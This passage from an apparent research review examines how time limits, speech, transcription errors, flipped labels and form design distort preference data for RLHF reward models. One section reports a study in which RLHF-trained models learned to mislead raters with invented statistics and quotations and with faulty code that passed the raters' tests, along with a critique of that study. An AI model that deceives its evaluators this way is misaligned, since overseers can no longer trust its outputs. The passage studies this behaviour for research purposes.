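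Speaking might not save much of that time. The comments averaged about 20 tokens, or roughly 15 words. Someone typing 30 words a minute would need 30 seconds to enter one, and speaking three times as fast would save only 20 of the 183 seconds. Raters probably spent most of the time when they weren't typing on reading and working out what was wrong.

Scheurer and colleagues had a language model use each comment to rewrite the summary. Human judges preferred the rewritten summary to the original 63.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the model rewrote the summary without a comment. The comments made a larger difference to how often the rewrite fixed the fault the rater had identified, raising it from 30.8% to 49.6%.

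The researchers then trained a model on rewritten summaries. It did worse than a system that generated 64 summaries and picked the best using a reward model trained on raters' comparisons. Combining the two methods worked best, producing summaries that judges preferred to human-written ones 50.8% of the time. Each method used the same number of examples, so giving comments took raters about three times as long as making comparisons. These results come from versions of GPT-3, and current models may follow comments better but also need them less.

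Scheurer's raters typed their comments, and none of the survey experiments asked people to criticise a model's response. These studies therefore don't show whether spoken critiques would be fuller than typed ones, or more useful for training. A developer could test this by randomly assigning raters to type or speak their critiques of the same responses, then comparing how often the resulting revisions fix the faults.

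### Feedback that nobody asked for

Users also criticise responses during ordinary conversations. Don-Yehiya and colleagues examined 300 chats from a public collection. After removing those that were offensive or not in English, they found 101 instances of feedback in 77 of the remaining 223 chats. In 37 instances, users repeated or rephrased a request, and in 24 they asked for clarification. Only nine were positive. The researchers point out that correcting a model may get the user a better answer, while thanking it has less practical value.

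This feedback takes no rater time, but it is harder to interpret than a click. The human reader found 101 instances of feedback. A language model searching the same chats found 134, of which 58 matched the human reader's. Some of the mismatches were debatable. In one chat, a chatbot explained how it worked and invited questions, and the user asked whether they could make it on their own computer. The language model counted this as a request for clarification, while the human reader took it as a new question.

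The software produced about 174,000 examples from a million conversations. The researchers trained three models on 8,448 of the positive ones. A human judge preferred the trained models' answers to those of the original versions in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. The original versions were base models that had only learned to continue text, so some of the improvement may come from learning how a chatbot replies.

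Don-Yehiya and colleagues also suggest comparing the responses before and after a user rephrases a request, assuming the second is better. But the second response may be better only because the request was clearer. Because satisfied users often leave without commenting, a developer who counts only explicit feedback will underestimate how often responses succeed.

### Transcripts, accents and tone

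Developers usually have to transcribe spoken comments before they can use them. Meitinger, van der Sluis and Schonlau (2024), in *Keep the noise down*, checked automatic transcripts of 212 recorded answers from a Dutch survey. The error rate averaged 20%, or about one correction needed for every five words spoken. In 61% of answers, an error changed the meaning of at least one word. Such errors often leave the overall opinion intact, but turning "isn't patronising" into "is patronising" would reverse a rater's comment. Background noise, such as a television, roughly doubled the error rate.

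Those recordings date from 2020, and speech recognition has improved since. Meitinger and colleagues found no significant differences by sex, age or education, but with 212 people they could reliably detect only gaps of about 19 percentage points or more. They did not test accents. A developer who hires raters in several countries should check a sample of transcripts from each accent group, because frequent errors in one group's transcripts would misrepresent its opinions more than the others'. Speaking may also appeal less to non-native speakers, some of the people it is supposed to help. Lenzner and Höhne cite a Spanish survey in which native speakers were more willing than others to answer by voice.

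Dictation lets raters see and correct errors before submitting a comment, and the developer doesn't have to store a recording of their voice. People nearby can overhear raters whether they dictate or record their comments, and Schober's respondents disclosed less by voice than by text.

Revilla and Couper's survey company transcribed recordings immediately and gave the researchers only the text. This protects privacy, since a voice might identify the speaker, but it removes the speaker's tone. "Great, another disclaimer" may be obviously sarcastic when spoken but could look like praise in a transcript. A developer who collects a click with every comment can usually do without the audio, because the click shows which response the rater preferred even when the transcript is ambiguous.

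## Timed and untimed judgments

A rater can take several minutes to reach a judgment that takes only a moment to click. Developers may limit that time, for example by moving the screen on after 90 seconds, or they may reward speed without a limit by paying for each pair judged. They may also just record how long each judgment takes, known as the response time. Time limits and paying by the pair can change what raters choose. Recording response times shouldn't, but it may help show how strongly raters felt.

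### How haste weakens a preference

Psychologists often describe choices between two options with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person gathers evidence moment by moment. Some of it favours one response and some the other, so the running total wanders, but on average it drifts towards the better-liked response at a rate v. The person chooses when the total reaches a boundary at distance a on either side of the starting point. A strong preference means a large v, and a cautious person has a large a. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the two formulas that follow:

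P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

P is the probability of choosing the better-liked response. The tanh function starts at 0 and levels off at 1, and time is in arbitrary units.

If v is 0.5 and a is 1, raters choose the better-liked response 73% of the time and take 0.92 time units on average. A common way to model haste is to move the boundaries closer to the start. If a falls to 0.5, raters choose the better-liked response 62% of the time and take 0.24 time units on average.

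The formula for P is the Bradley-Terry formula with 2av in place of the difference between the scores. A developer who fits the Bradley-Terry model to these choices would therefore estimate a score gap of 1 from the patient raters and 0.5 from the hurried ones, although the preference is the same.

If everyone hurries equally, the measured gaps between responses all shrink by the same proportion and the ranking stays the same. The developer needs about four times as many hurried choices to be equally sure which response raters prefer, but each decision takes about a quarter of the time, so the main added burden is the time the extra raters spend reading the responses. Hurrying does more harm when raters rush some kinds of pairs and not others. If they rush only pairs of long responses, the reward model will learn that differences between long responses matter less.

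*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to understand the boundary. People become surer as they gather evidence, but waiting has a downside, so they must decide when to stop. Paying by the pair gives them more reason to stop sooner, which should move the boundary closer. A fixed time limit doesn't affect quick decisions, but it forces people who are still undecided to answer with the evidence they have.

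### How a limit can reverse a preference

In the simple model, haste brings the boundaries closer together and moves P towards one half, but P stays above one half as long as v is positive. A time limit can therefore change which response raters choose more often only if it changes v, which depends on the evidence they have time to find.

Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. One answer is confident and well laid out but gives the wrong number of days, and the other is plain but correct. A rater with 20 seconds judges mainly by layout and tone, and so gathers evidence for the wrong answer at a rate of 0.4. A rater with time to look up the figure gathers evidence for the correct answer at a rate of 0.6. (Both rates are invented.) If a is 1 for both raters, the wrong answer wins 69% of the hurried choices but only 23% of the unhurried ones. A developer using the hurried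 choices would fit a gap of 0.8 in favour of the wrong answer, instead of the gap of 1.2 in favour of the correct answer that the unhurried choices would give.

In practice, the rate would change while the rater reads. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) describes a version of the model in which the rate depends on which option the person is looking at. A time limit that expires before the rater has looked properly at the second response could therefore affect the choice, even when the rater has nothing to look up.

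Time limits are riskiest when raters judge qualities that take time to check, such as whether a program works. They matter less for jokes, since the developer may want the rater's first reaction.

### Experiments with time limits

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to check models' work under time limits. Thirty-five experienced readers judged answers to questions about passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. Each answer gave one of two options and an argument for it, and the reader had three minutes to decide whether it was right. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each computer program, which they could test. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and compared models before and after RLHF. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments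 and the other on general preferences from Arena.

| | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but raters approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. Some of the trained models' arguments contained invented statistics or quotations, and some of their faulty programs passed every test a rater wrote.

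The three-minute limit restricted the readers. At 240 words a minute, a person covers about 700 words in that time, less than a fifth of an average passage, and the readers used all of their time both before and after training. But stopping early can't fully explain the results, because in the simple model it would lead people to accept at most half of the wrong answers, and these readers accepted 65% to 70%. The arguments probably gave them misleading evidence.

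The study does not show how much of this was due to the time limit, because nobody judged the same outputs without one. Readers with more time might have believed the same arguments. The training also did not specifically reward models for fooling hurried people. The labels for the task-specific reward model came from people whom earlier researchers had told to do their best without a time limit, and the programming reward depended on two simple automated tests.

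Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found a different problem, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. During training, the software cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no passage at all, so they could reward arguments only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults and switched to a newer model, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not rerun the other two settings or the human judgments. Their objection weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, but the raters still misjudged the outputs they saw.

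*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) comes closer to isolating the effect of the time limit. Judges at first had 60 seconds to answer a question about a passage, sometimes with the help of written arguments. After several judges said they could not read the arguments in time, the researchers allowed 90 seconds for half of the examples in the next round and 120 seconds for half of those in the round after that. Accuracy rose only slightly, and most clearly among judges who had no arguments to read. All three limits were short, so we can't tell from this experiment how well the judges would have done with half an hour.

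Results from other labelling tasks are mixed. *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024), a paper on limiting how long crowdworkers can view images, cites a study that found unexpected benefits from limiting the time for relevance judgments (decisions about whether a document suits a search). It also cites an experiment in which images altered to fool computer vision fooled people who had little time to look. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people rely more on an AI's suggestion when they have limited time.

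*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the drift-diffusion model accounted for both the accuracy and the speed of people's choices under high and low time pressure. The participants chose between familiar foods, which they could recognise at a glance, so the result is weak evidence about judgments that require minutes of reading.

There is also little direct evidence on payment. In the experiment with suggested labels described earlier, Beck and colleagues randomly offered some of the 2,784 participants a bonus for accuracy, but it had no consistent effect. In the earlier research they review, performance pay increased effort in some studies but not others, and higher fixed pay did not reliably improve labels. Developers therefore can't assume that an accuracy bonus will cancel the incentive to hurry when workers are paid per pair.

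None of these experiments randomly assigned time limits to raters comparing two model responses, so the best reason to expect reversals in preference data is still the argument that time affects what raters can see.

### What response time adds to a choice

Choices alone reveal little about the strength of a lopsided preference. When a is 1, a preference of strength 2 wins 98.2% of choices and a preference of strength 3 wins 99.8%. A hundred raters could easily choose the same way on both pairs, but they would take about 31% less time to decide on the pair with the stronger preference.

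Combining the two formulas recovers the strength from choices and times. If each choice of the better-liked response counts as +1 and each choice of the other as −1, the mean choice is tanh(av), and dividing it by the mean time gives v/a. In the earlier example, 73% of choices count as +1 and 27% as −1, so the mean choice is 0.46. Dividing this by the mean time of 0.92 gives 0.5, which is the correct v when a is 1.

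Sawarni and colleagues prove that using response times can greatly reduce the number of comparisons a developer needs. The error in the estimated scores grows exponentially with the strength of the preferences when only choices are recorded, but much more slowly when response times are used. For a single pair that many raters judge, their formulas give the following figures when a is 1.

| Strength of preference (v) | Choices for the better-liked response | Mean time | Choices without times worth one choice with a time |
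|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 34 |

Response time helps most when raters already agree and adds little when the two responses are close. It could still improve a reward model, whose scores need to reflect both which response is better and by how much.

Most pairs in preference data have too few raters for a reliable mean decision time. Sawarni and colleagues therefore predict the mean time from the responses, and design the calculation so that small errors in this prediction barely affect the scores. Their method beat one based on choices alone in tests on synthetic and semi-synthetic data, including a task about preferences between images. These tests show that the method works when decision times roughly follow the model, but they don't show that raters' times follow it.

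Haste raises this ratio but shrinks the Bradley-Terry gap. For the hurried raters in the example, v/a is 0.5/0.5, or 1, so their preference looks twice as strong as it is. A developer who has both figures could in principle correct for haste by multiplying them. The gap is 2av and the ratio is v/a, so their product is 2v², which doesn't depend on a. The product is 0.5 for both patient and hurried raters, which gives the correct v of 0.5. The correction works only if the developer can measure deciding time separately from reading time.

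In one test on real choices, Echenique and colleagues used data from people choosing between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later. They fitted each person's preferences to 100 choices and predicted 40 others, with an average error rate of 6%. Predictions that used response times were better than those based on choices alone. But choosing between two sums takes little reading, and each person made many similar choices.

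Response time might also help when raters disagree. Suppose seven raters in ten prefer the first response with a strength of 1, while the other three prefer the second with a strength of 3. If a is 1, the first response wins about 62% of choices, but the average strength is 0.7 − 0.9, or −0.2, which favours the second. Dividing the mean choice by the mean time also gives the wrong winner, because that method is valid only when everyone has the same preference. Echenique and colleagues instead give each choice a weight that depends on its response time, without needing to know who made it, and prove that the weighted choices average out to the true mean strength.

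The proof assumes that all raters share the same boundary. A rater who clicks quickly out of boredom would appear to have strong preferences, and their answers would count for more. A developer would also have to accept that strong preferences should outweigh a larger number of mild ones, which is a judgment about fairness that no measurement can settle.

In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) use response times to help a reward model adapt to a new rater from a few examples. They argue that choices alone can't support this, but their proof concerns a simple one-layer network. Under the same assumptions, ordinary logistic regression could recover a rater's preferences from enough choices, so the limitation seems to come from the network rather than the data.

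### Why the signal is weak for text

Kaufmann and colleagues tested ResponseRank, a method that uses response times, on MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of model responses judged by 227 crowdworkers. Unusually, MultiPref includes how long each judgment took. ResponseRank groups comparisons by rater and similar text length, ranks those in each group by speed, and trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to the faster ones. It does this without the exact formulas of the drift-diffusion model. In simulations where raters differed in speed, ResponseRank needed only 61% to 83% as much data as the Bradley-Terry model to do equally well.

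On MultiPref, ranking by response time was no better than ranking at random. The table shows the trained reward models' average scores over 30 runs on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models.

| What the ranking used | Score |
|---|---|
| No ranking (Bradley-Terry only) | 52.6% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Raters' own description of a preference as slight or clear | 53.2% |
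| Agreement among four raters | 55.6% |

The improvement from using agreement shows that ResponseRank can benefit from a good measure of preference strength. Kaufmann and colleagues think response time failed mainly because the recorded time included other tasks: MultiPref's raters also had to state how strong their preference was, judge separate qualities and justify their choices. A rater who had a clear favourite but took a long time to explain why would therefore appear undecided.

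Even without these extra steps, reading takes up much of the recorded time. In the mouse-tracking study below, a prompt and its two responses totaled between 52 and 825 words. At 240 words a minute, reading them would take between 13 seconds and nearly three and a half minutes, so a difference of a few seconds in decision time would be hard to detect. Audio adds a minimum playing time, which helps explain why listeners took longer per pair than readers in Broukhim's experiment. Grouping pairs by length removes only part of this variation, since a paragraph about tax law takes longer to read than a recipe of the same length.

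Raters also differ in speed. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared pairs of short stories, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. Each pair contained 800 to 1,200 words, so the fastest reader would have had to read at least 440 words a minute, even with no time spent on the six questions, and was probably skimming. But the slower readers did not agree with each other either, since agreement across the group was close to chance and removing any one reader changed the overall result by only 2 to 4 percentage points.

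When raters skim, a quick judgment no longer indicates a strong preference, because a rater who skips half of each response will be quick whether or not the choice is easy. Comparing each rater's response times only with their own other times corrects for raters who are generally fast, but not for those who read some pairs carefully and skim others.

### What raters do with the time

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded how raters read. They blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of model responses, so that raters had to move the mouse over words to reveal them. Three hundred people judged ten pairs each, with three people per pair.

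Raters reread something in 54% of trials. They reread the response they eventually chose in 38.4% of trials, the rejected response in 25.4% and the prompt in 26.1%. Of those who reread anything, 74% returned to their chosen response last. The researchers suggest these raters were checking their choice before submitting it. Raters also tended to skip the later parts of responses, where an important caveat or error might be.

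Raters who reread responses tended to agree more with others, while longer reading times and more movement between sections were associated with less agreement. The second pattern fits the drift-diffusion model, in which close pairs take longer and divide raters more evenly. Rereading may instead indicate care. Neither result shows what would happen if a developer gave raters more time, because a pair's difficulty could affect both how people read and whether they agree. Having to reveal text with a mouse may also change how people read it.

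A record of how an annotator read the responses is more informative to a developer than the total time. An annotator who took ninety seconds may have read both responses once slowly, read them twice quickly, or glanced at them and then taken a phone call.

### Choosing a limit or a minimum time

The choice of time limit depends on what the reward model should learn. If the developer wants first impressions, such as which of two greetings sounds friendlier, a short limit may be reasonable. If raters are supposed to check facts or code, the limit has to leave time for checking.

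Developers can safely set a time limit by first running a pilot without one, recording how long careful raters take, and then allowing enough time for about 95% of their judgments, with separate limits for short and long pairs. Raters who run out of time should be able to say so, because forcing them to choose makes them guess. Another rater can then judge the pair without a limit. The pilot can also help set pay rates for each length of pair, so that careful raters don't earn less for long ones.

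If the budget requires a tighter time limit, some raters should judge the same pairs without a limit. If the hurried raters choose the same winners by smaller majorities, the developer can compensate by collecting more judgments. If they choose different winners, especially where one response contains an error, more judgments under that limit won't help.

The case for a minimum time is weaker than it may seem. In *Much Ado About Time* (2016), a study of video labelling, slower workers were only marginally more accurate. Time spent had a correlation of 0.227 with recall (the share of correct labels that workers found) and 0.036 with precision (the share of their labels that were correct). *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) reports that people who took longer did better on some items and worse or about the same on others. Raters can also wait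 out a button that is disabled for 30 seconds without reading.

Some developers might prefer to let raters work at their own pace and delete the fastest answers afterwards. In the simple drift-diffusion model, this does not improve accuracy on any particular pair, because fast and slow choices are equally likely to favour the better-liked response. Across a whole dataset, it mostly removes answers to easy pairs. Suppose 200 answers fall below the cut-off, 60 of them random clicks and 140 from easy pairs that raters get right 98% of the time. Deleting them removes about 33 wrong answers and 167 right ones.

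Real raters may depart from the simple model in either direction. Echenique and colleagues note that errors are often faster than correct answers on difficult tasks, which the model can reproduce if people start out leaning towards one option. A rater who expects the longer response to be better might behave this way, and deleting fast answers would then help. But if raters lower their standards as they grow impatient, their slowest answers will be the least accurate, and deleting fast answers will leave those in the data.

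A better filter would look for signs that a rater did not read. De Langis and colleagues removed the 1.9% of trials in which people had uncovered less than 10% of the words. They kept the threshold low partly because a rater can sometimes reject a response after a few lines. Without mouse tracking, a developer can look for raters who are as fast on long, close pairs as on short, obvious ones, then check their answers on pairs with a known winner. A quick answer from a rater who slows down for harder pairs is probably worth keeping.

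## What the medium's effects do to a reward model

Haste, a dull synthetic voice and a misheard answer can change some labels in a dataset. The harm to the reward model depends partly on how many labels change, but more on whether the changes consistently favour one kind of response.

### Random and directional errors

Suppose 80% of raters prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, but the buttons are so small that raters hit the one they didn't intend 10% of the time. The correct answer then wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, of the recorded choices. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds of winning, so the fitted gap falls from 1.39 to 1.05, but the correct answer still scores higher. In general, a flip rate of ε multiplies the win rate's distance from 50% by 1 − 2ε, so the ranking stays the same as long as fewer than half the labels flip. In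 this case, the developer needs about 1.6 times as many labels to be equally sure which answer raters prefer.

Suppose a longer response is slightly worse than a shorter one. Without the medium's influence, it would trail by 0.3 and win 43% of choices. But the screen layout makes length look impressive, which adds 0.5 to the longer response's score, so it leads by 0.2 and wins 55% of choices. Collecting more labels then makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer. The worse response comes out ahead about 82% of the time with 100 labels and more than 99.9% of the time with 1,000.

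A length bonus of 0.5 changes the winner only where the longer response trails by less than 0.5, meaning that no more than 62% of raters would otherwise prefer the shorter one. But the reward model may apply the bonus far beyond the pairs that raters saw. Length is a property of every response, so the model can learn to reward it on any prompt, whereas slips of the finger are unrelated to the text and give the model no pattern to learn.

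Some consistent rating errors do little harm to a reward model. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models performed about as well after the researchers shifted the whole rating scale. Such errors matter more when a system has to predict the scores themselves. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) simulated raters who scored consistently too high or too low, or who used only part of the scale. When half the training data came from these raters, the system's predictions explained less than 40% of the variation in scores.

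### Training on flipped labels

Experiments with deliberately corrupted data mostly support the arithmetic for random errors. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models of several sizes. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, but their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. Accuracy doesn't reflect this change because it depends only on which response gets the higher score.

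Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran a similar experiment on about 161,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Wu measured the reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses in a set of test pairs. The margin halved when 16% of pairs were flipped for an 86-million-parameter model, and when 33% were flipped for a 2-billion-parameter model. The arithmetic above predicts halving at 25% for close pairs, between the two results. The smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points at 10% flipped, 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%.

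Besides shrinking the margins, flipping 30% of the labels made the small model choose a different winner from the uncorrupted model on 20% of test pairs. Accuracy fell by much less because some of these changes corrected wrong predictions. The correlation between a response's length and its score also rose from 0.16 to 0.29, although the flips did not favour longer responses. Longer responses tended to rank higher even when Wu flipped half the labels, which leaves no information in them. That tendency must have come from the model or the training process. Random errors by raters may therefore increase the influence of a bias that the raters did not cause.

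Which labels Wu flipped made a large difference. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the small model changed its winner on 40% of test pairs. Reversing the 30% with the largest margins changed it on 23%. This is worrying because a medium is most likely to influence close pairs. However, Wu reversed every label in each group, and no realistic medium would reverse every close pair, so the experiment is better evidence about consistent errors on close pairs than about occasional mistakes.

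Wu also tested how well the corrupted models selected responses. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and Wu took the one each reward model scored highest. These picks got worse as the flip rate rose, and at 50% they were no better than random. Yet the corrupted models' scores for their own picks kept rising as the number of responses to choose from grew. Wu judged the picks with the uncorrupted reward model, which gave that model an advantage, and no people compared them. But *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which a 10% increase in flips could cut a trained model's win rate by 30%, so a reward model's stable accuracy is only weak evidence that flips won't harm the model trained with it.

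### Choices that raters did not recognise

In a separate experiment, Wu asked 50 people to choose between two model responses on each of 20 prompts. After some choices, Wu showed them one response on a new page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a reason. On four prompts per person, Wu secretly swapped in the response they had rejected. Participants missed 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

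In one case, a participant chose an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be linked with the devil. The next page showed the response the participant had rejected, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon. The participant praised it for accurately describing how bright the object was.

This does not mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because the software recorded participants' real choices before the swaps. About 35% of their explanations fitted the response they had originally chosen, while 21% fitted the swapped one. Most of the rest were too vague to tell. Some people may have noticed a swap without mentioning it, since 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. The experiment shows that people often fail to remember or check their choices, but it doesn't measure how often they choose wrongly. The flip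 rates in Wu's training experiments were not estimates of real error rates either.

The result still suggests that if speech recognition turns "the second one" into "the first one", raters may not correct the mistake even when the page displays the recorded choice. Wu's page showed only one response, so showing both with the recorded choice highlighted might work better, though nobody has tested this. Comments are also a less reliable check on clicks than they seem, because raters may give reasons for whichever response is on the screen, even if they didn't choose it.

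### Corrections that assume random errors

Large datasets and robust training methods largely absorb random labelling errors. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) generated 300,000 labels from the Bradley-Terry model, 33.6% of which differed from a noiseless rater's labels. Performance followed the same general trend as with clean labels, though less neatly, and the researchers suspect that the noise needs more data to average out. However, this test covered only the kind of error that the Bradley-Terry formula expects.

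If a developer knows the flip rate, they can also correct for it directly. Subtracting ε from the recorded win rate and dividing by 1 − 2ε recovers the original figure. In the example with small buttons, (0.74 − 0.1) / 0.8 is 0.8. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the equivalent correction for direct preference optimization:

corrected penalty = ((1 − ε) × penalty for the recorded label − ε × penalty for the opposite label) / (1 − 2ε)

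The same correction makes the error in the length example worse. The inferior response won 55% of choices there, and assuming that 10% of choices were randomly flipped would raise this to 56%. The fitted gap in its favour would grow from 0.20 to 0.25.

Xu and colleagues allow the flip rate to differ between pairs, which is more realistic because long responses are harder to judge. Their method estimates the rate from features such as the average length of the two responses and how much their lengths differ. These features don't include which response is longer, so two pairs with identical features get the same correction even if raters chose the longer response in one and the shorter response in the other. The method can therefore give less weight to pairs that raters find confusing, but its length features can't represent a preference for the longer response.

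Researchers also tend to test robust methods on random errors. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, follows what it calls a standard protocol of flipping a fixed proportion of randomly chosen pairs. Doing well on such a test doesn't show that a method can handle data from an interface that favours long answers.

### Errors that raters share

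Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that shared working conditions could also shift raters' preferences in the same direction. They propose that raters under prolonged strain, such as from reading about abuse or suicide, may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and validation. This hypothesis is untested. Most public evidence of such strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and it is unclear how often people who compare model responses work under similar conditions.

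Their arithmetic applies to any influence that many labels share, including the medium. If a fraction f of labels is collected under conditions that raise a response's chance of winning by δ, its overall chance rises by f × δ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, the rise is 3 points. An evenly matched pair then splits 53–47, and the fitted reward gap between the two responses is 0.12.

Later training can magnify a gap this small. In an idealised version of RLHF, a change of Δr in the reward gap between two responses multiplies the odds of the language model producing the favoured one over the other by exp(Δr/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If λ is 0.1, a change of 0.12 multiplies the odds by 3.3. Real training may not reach this ideal, but a three-point shift isn't necessarily harmless.

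Shared conditions also reduce how much a developer learns from hiring more raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgments within a group. Dividing 1,000 by 1 + 199 × 0.1 gives the equivalent of 48 independent raters. The standard error for an evenly matched pair rises from 1.6 percentage points to about 7, so a temporary problem at one site could decide a close pair. The correlation does not change the average shift of 3 points.

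### Pooling judgments from several media

A developer who combines text and speech judgments without recording the medium also trains on an average, and which response scores higher can depend on the share of judgments from each medium. Suppose, with invented figures, that 73% of readers prefer response A to response B, but only 18% of listeners do. With equal numbers of judgments from readers and listeners, A wins 46% of the pooled choices and gets the lower score. If 70% of the judgments come from readers, A wins 57% and gets the higher score.

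In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects raters' choices but isn't in the reward model's input. They prove that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, a standard reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of beating the others.

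Suppose 60% of raters read three responses and rank a bulleted list first, a short paragraph second and a long paragraph third. The other 40% listen to them and rank the short paragraph first, the long paragraph second and the list last. The list beats each paragraph in 60% of comparisons. The short paragraph beats the list in only 40% but beats the long paragraph every time, so it averages 70%. The reward model therefore gives the short paragraph the highest score, although most raters prefer the list. If the developer had left out the long paragraph, the list would have come first.

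Real data follow this rule only approximately. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that a dataset contains only a small sample of possible comparisons, from which the reward model must generalise to other prompts. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the ranking still matches raters' average preferences if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. A medium that makes lists tedious does not meet this condition.

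Their experiment used HH-RLHF, where some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer 52% of the time, and one trained on the harmlessness labels did so 4% of the time. A model trained on both sets preferred it 25% of the time, a compromise that reflected neither group's preferences. The preferences of people who read responses and people who listen to them probably differ much less than those of these two groups, so any compromise between them may be harder to notice.

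### Five versions of one form

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues tested whether the design of a labelling form affects models trained on the labels. They randomly assigned 917 people to one of five versions of a form that asked whether a tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. Each of the 3,000 tweets had three annotators per version. The researchers then trained a separate set of models on each version's labels for 2,250 of the tweets and tested them on the other 750.

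The table gives the share of labels that marked a tweet as hateful or offensive, and how well the resulting models predicted labels pooled from all five versions. Balanced accuracy averages a model's accuracy on tweets with the label and on tweets without it, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Version of the form | Marked hateful | Marked offensive | Balanced accuracy, hateful | Balanced accuracy, offensive |
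|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% | 0.690 | 0.772 |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% | 0.704 | 0.792 |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% | 0.681 | 0.802 |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% | 0.701 | 0.797 |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% | 0.696 | 0.794 |

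No version was clearly best. The single screen produced the fewest hate speech and offensive language labels and the weakest models for offensive language, but its hate speech labels were the easiest for all five sets of models to predict. Models did not do better when the test labels came from the same version of the form as their training labels. One would expect that advantage if a version's labels reflected a distinctive idea of hate speech, so its absence suggests that much of the difference between versions was noise or annotators' general readiness to say yes.

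Training evidently smoothed out many of the differences between labels from different versions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the majority labels for hate speech agreed across versions at 0.48 to 0.60, while the models' predictions agreed at 0.75 to 0.84. Some differences remained, especially for offensive language, where predictions from the single-screen models agreed with the others at only 0.68 to 0.75. Some of this remaining disagreement could come from the raters, because different people used each version and the researchers did not train models on labels from two groups who used the same version.

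The annotators labeled tweets for hate speech and offensive language rather than choosing between model responses. A form that makes people more likely to say yes would probably matter less for comparisons, since it affects both responses. Everyone also read the tweets on a screen and clicked their answers, so the experiment tested form layout, not a change from text to speech.

### Finding and removing a bias

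If a medium makes raters favour a visible feature such as length or formatting, a developer may be able to find that preference in the data. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't require choosing the features in advance. For each pair of responses, the method turns both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then describes each difference using about four of 32 possible features. A language model names the features, and a regression estimates how each one affects the chance that raters prefer a response, holding the difference in word count constant.

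The researchers applied this method to seven datasets. On Arena, headings, lists and bold text were associated with a win rate 19 percentage points higher. In Community Alignment, using paragraphs instead of bullet points was associated with a win rate 48 points lower. Preferences for layout plausibly come from the medium, since people can see formatting but can't hear it. But these are correlations, so the features may not have caused the choices they predict.

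The datasets also contradicted one another. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. A developer who mixes these datasets may train on opposing preferences. The datasets differ in their users, prompts and responses as well as their interfaces, so we can't isolate the effect of any one interface from these contradictions.

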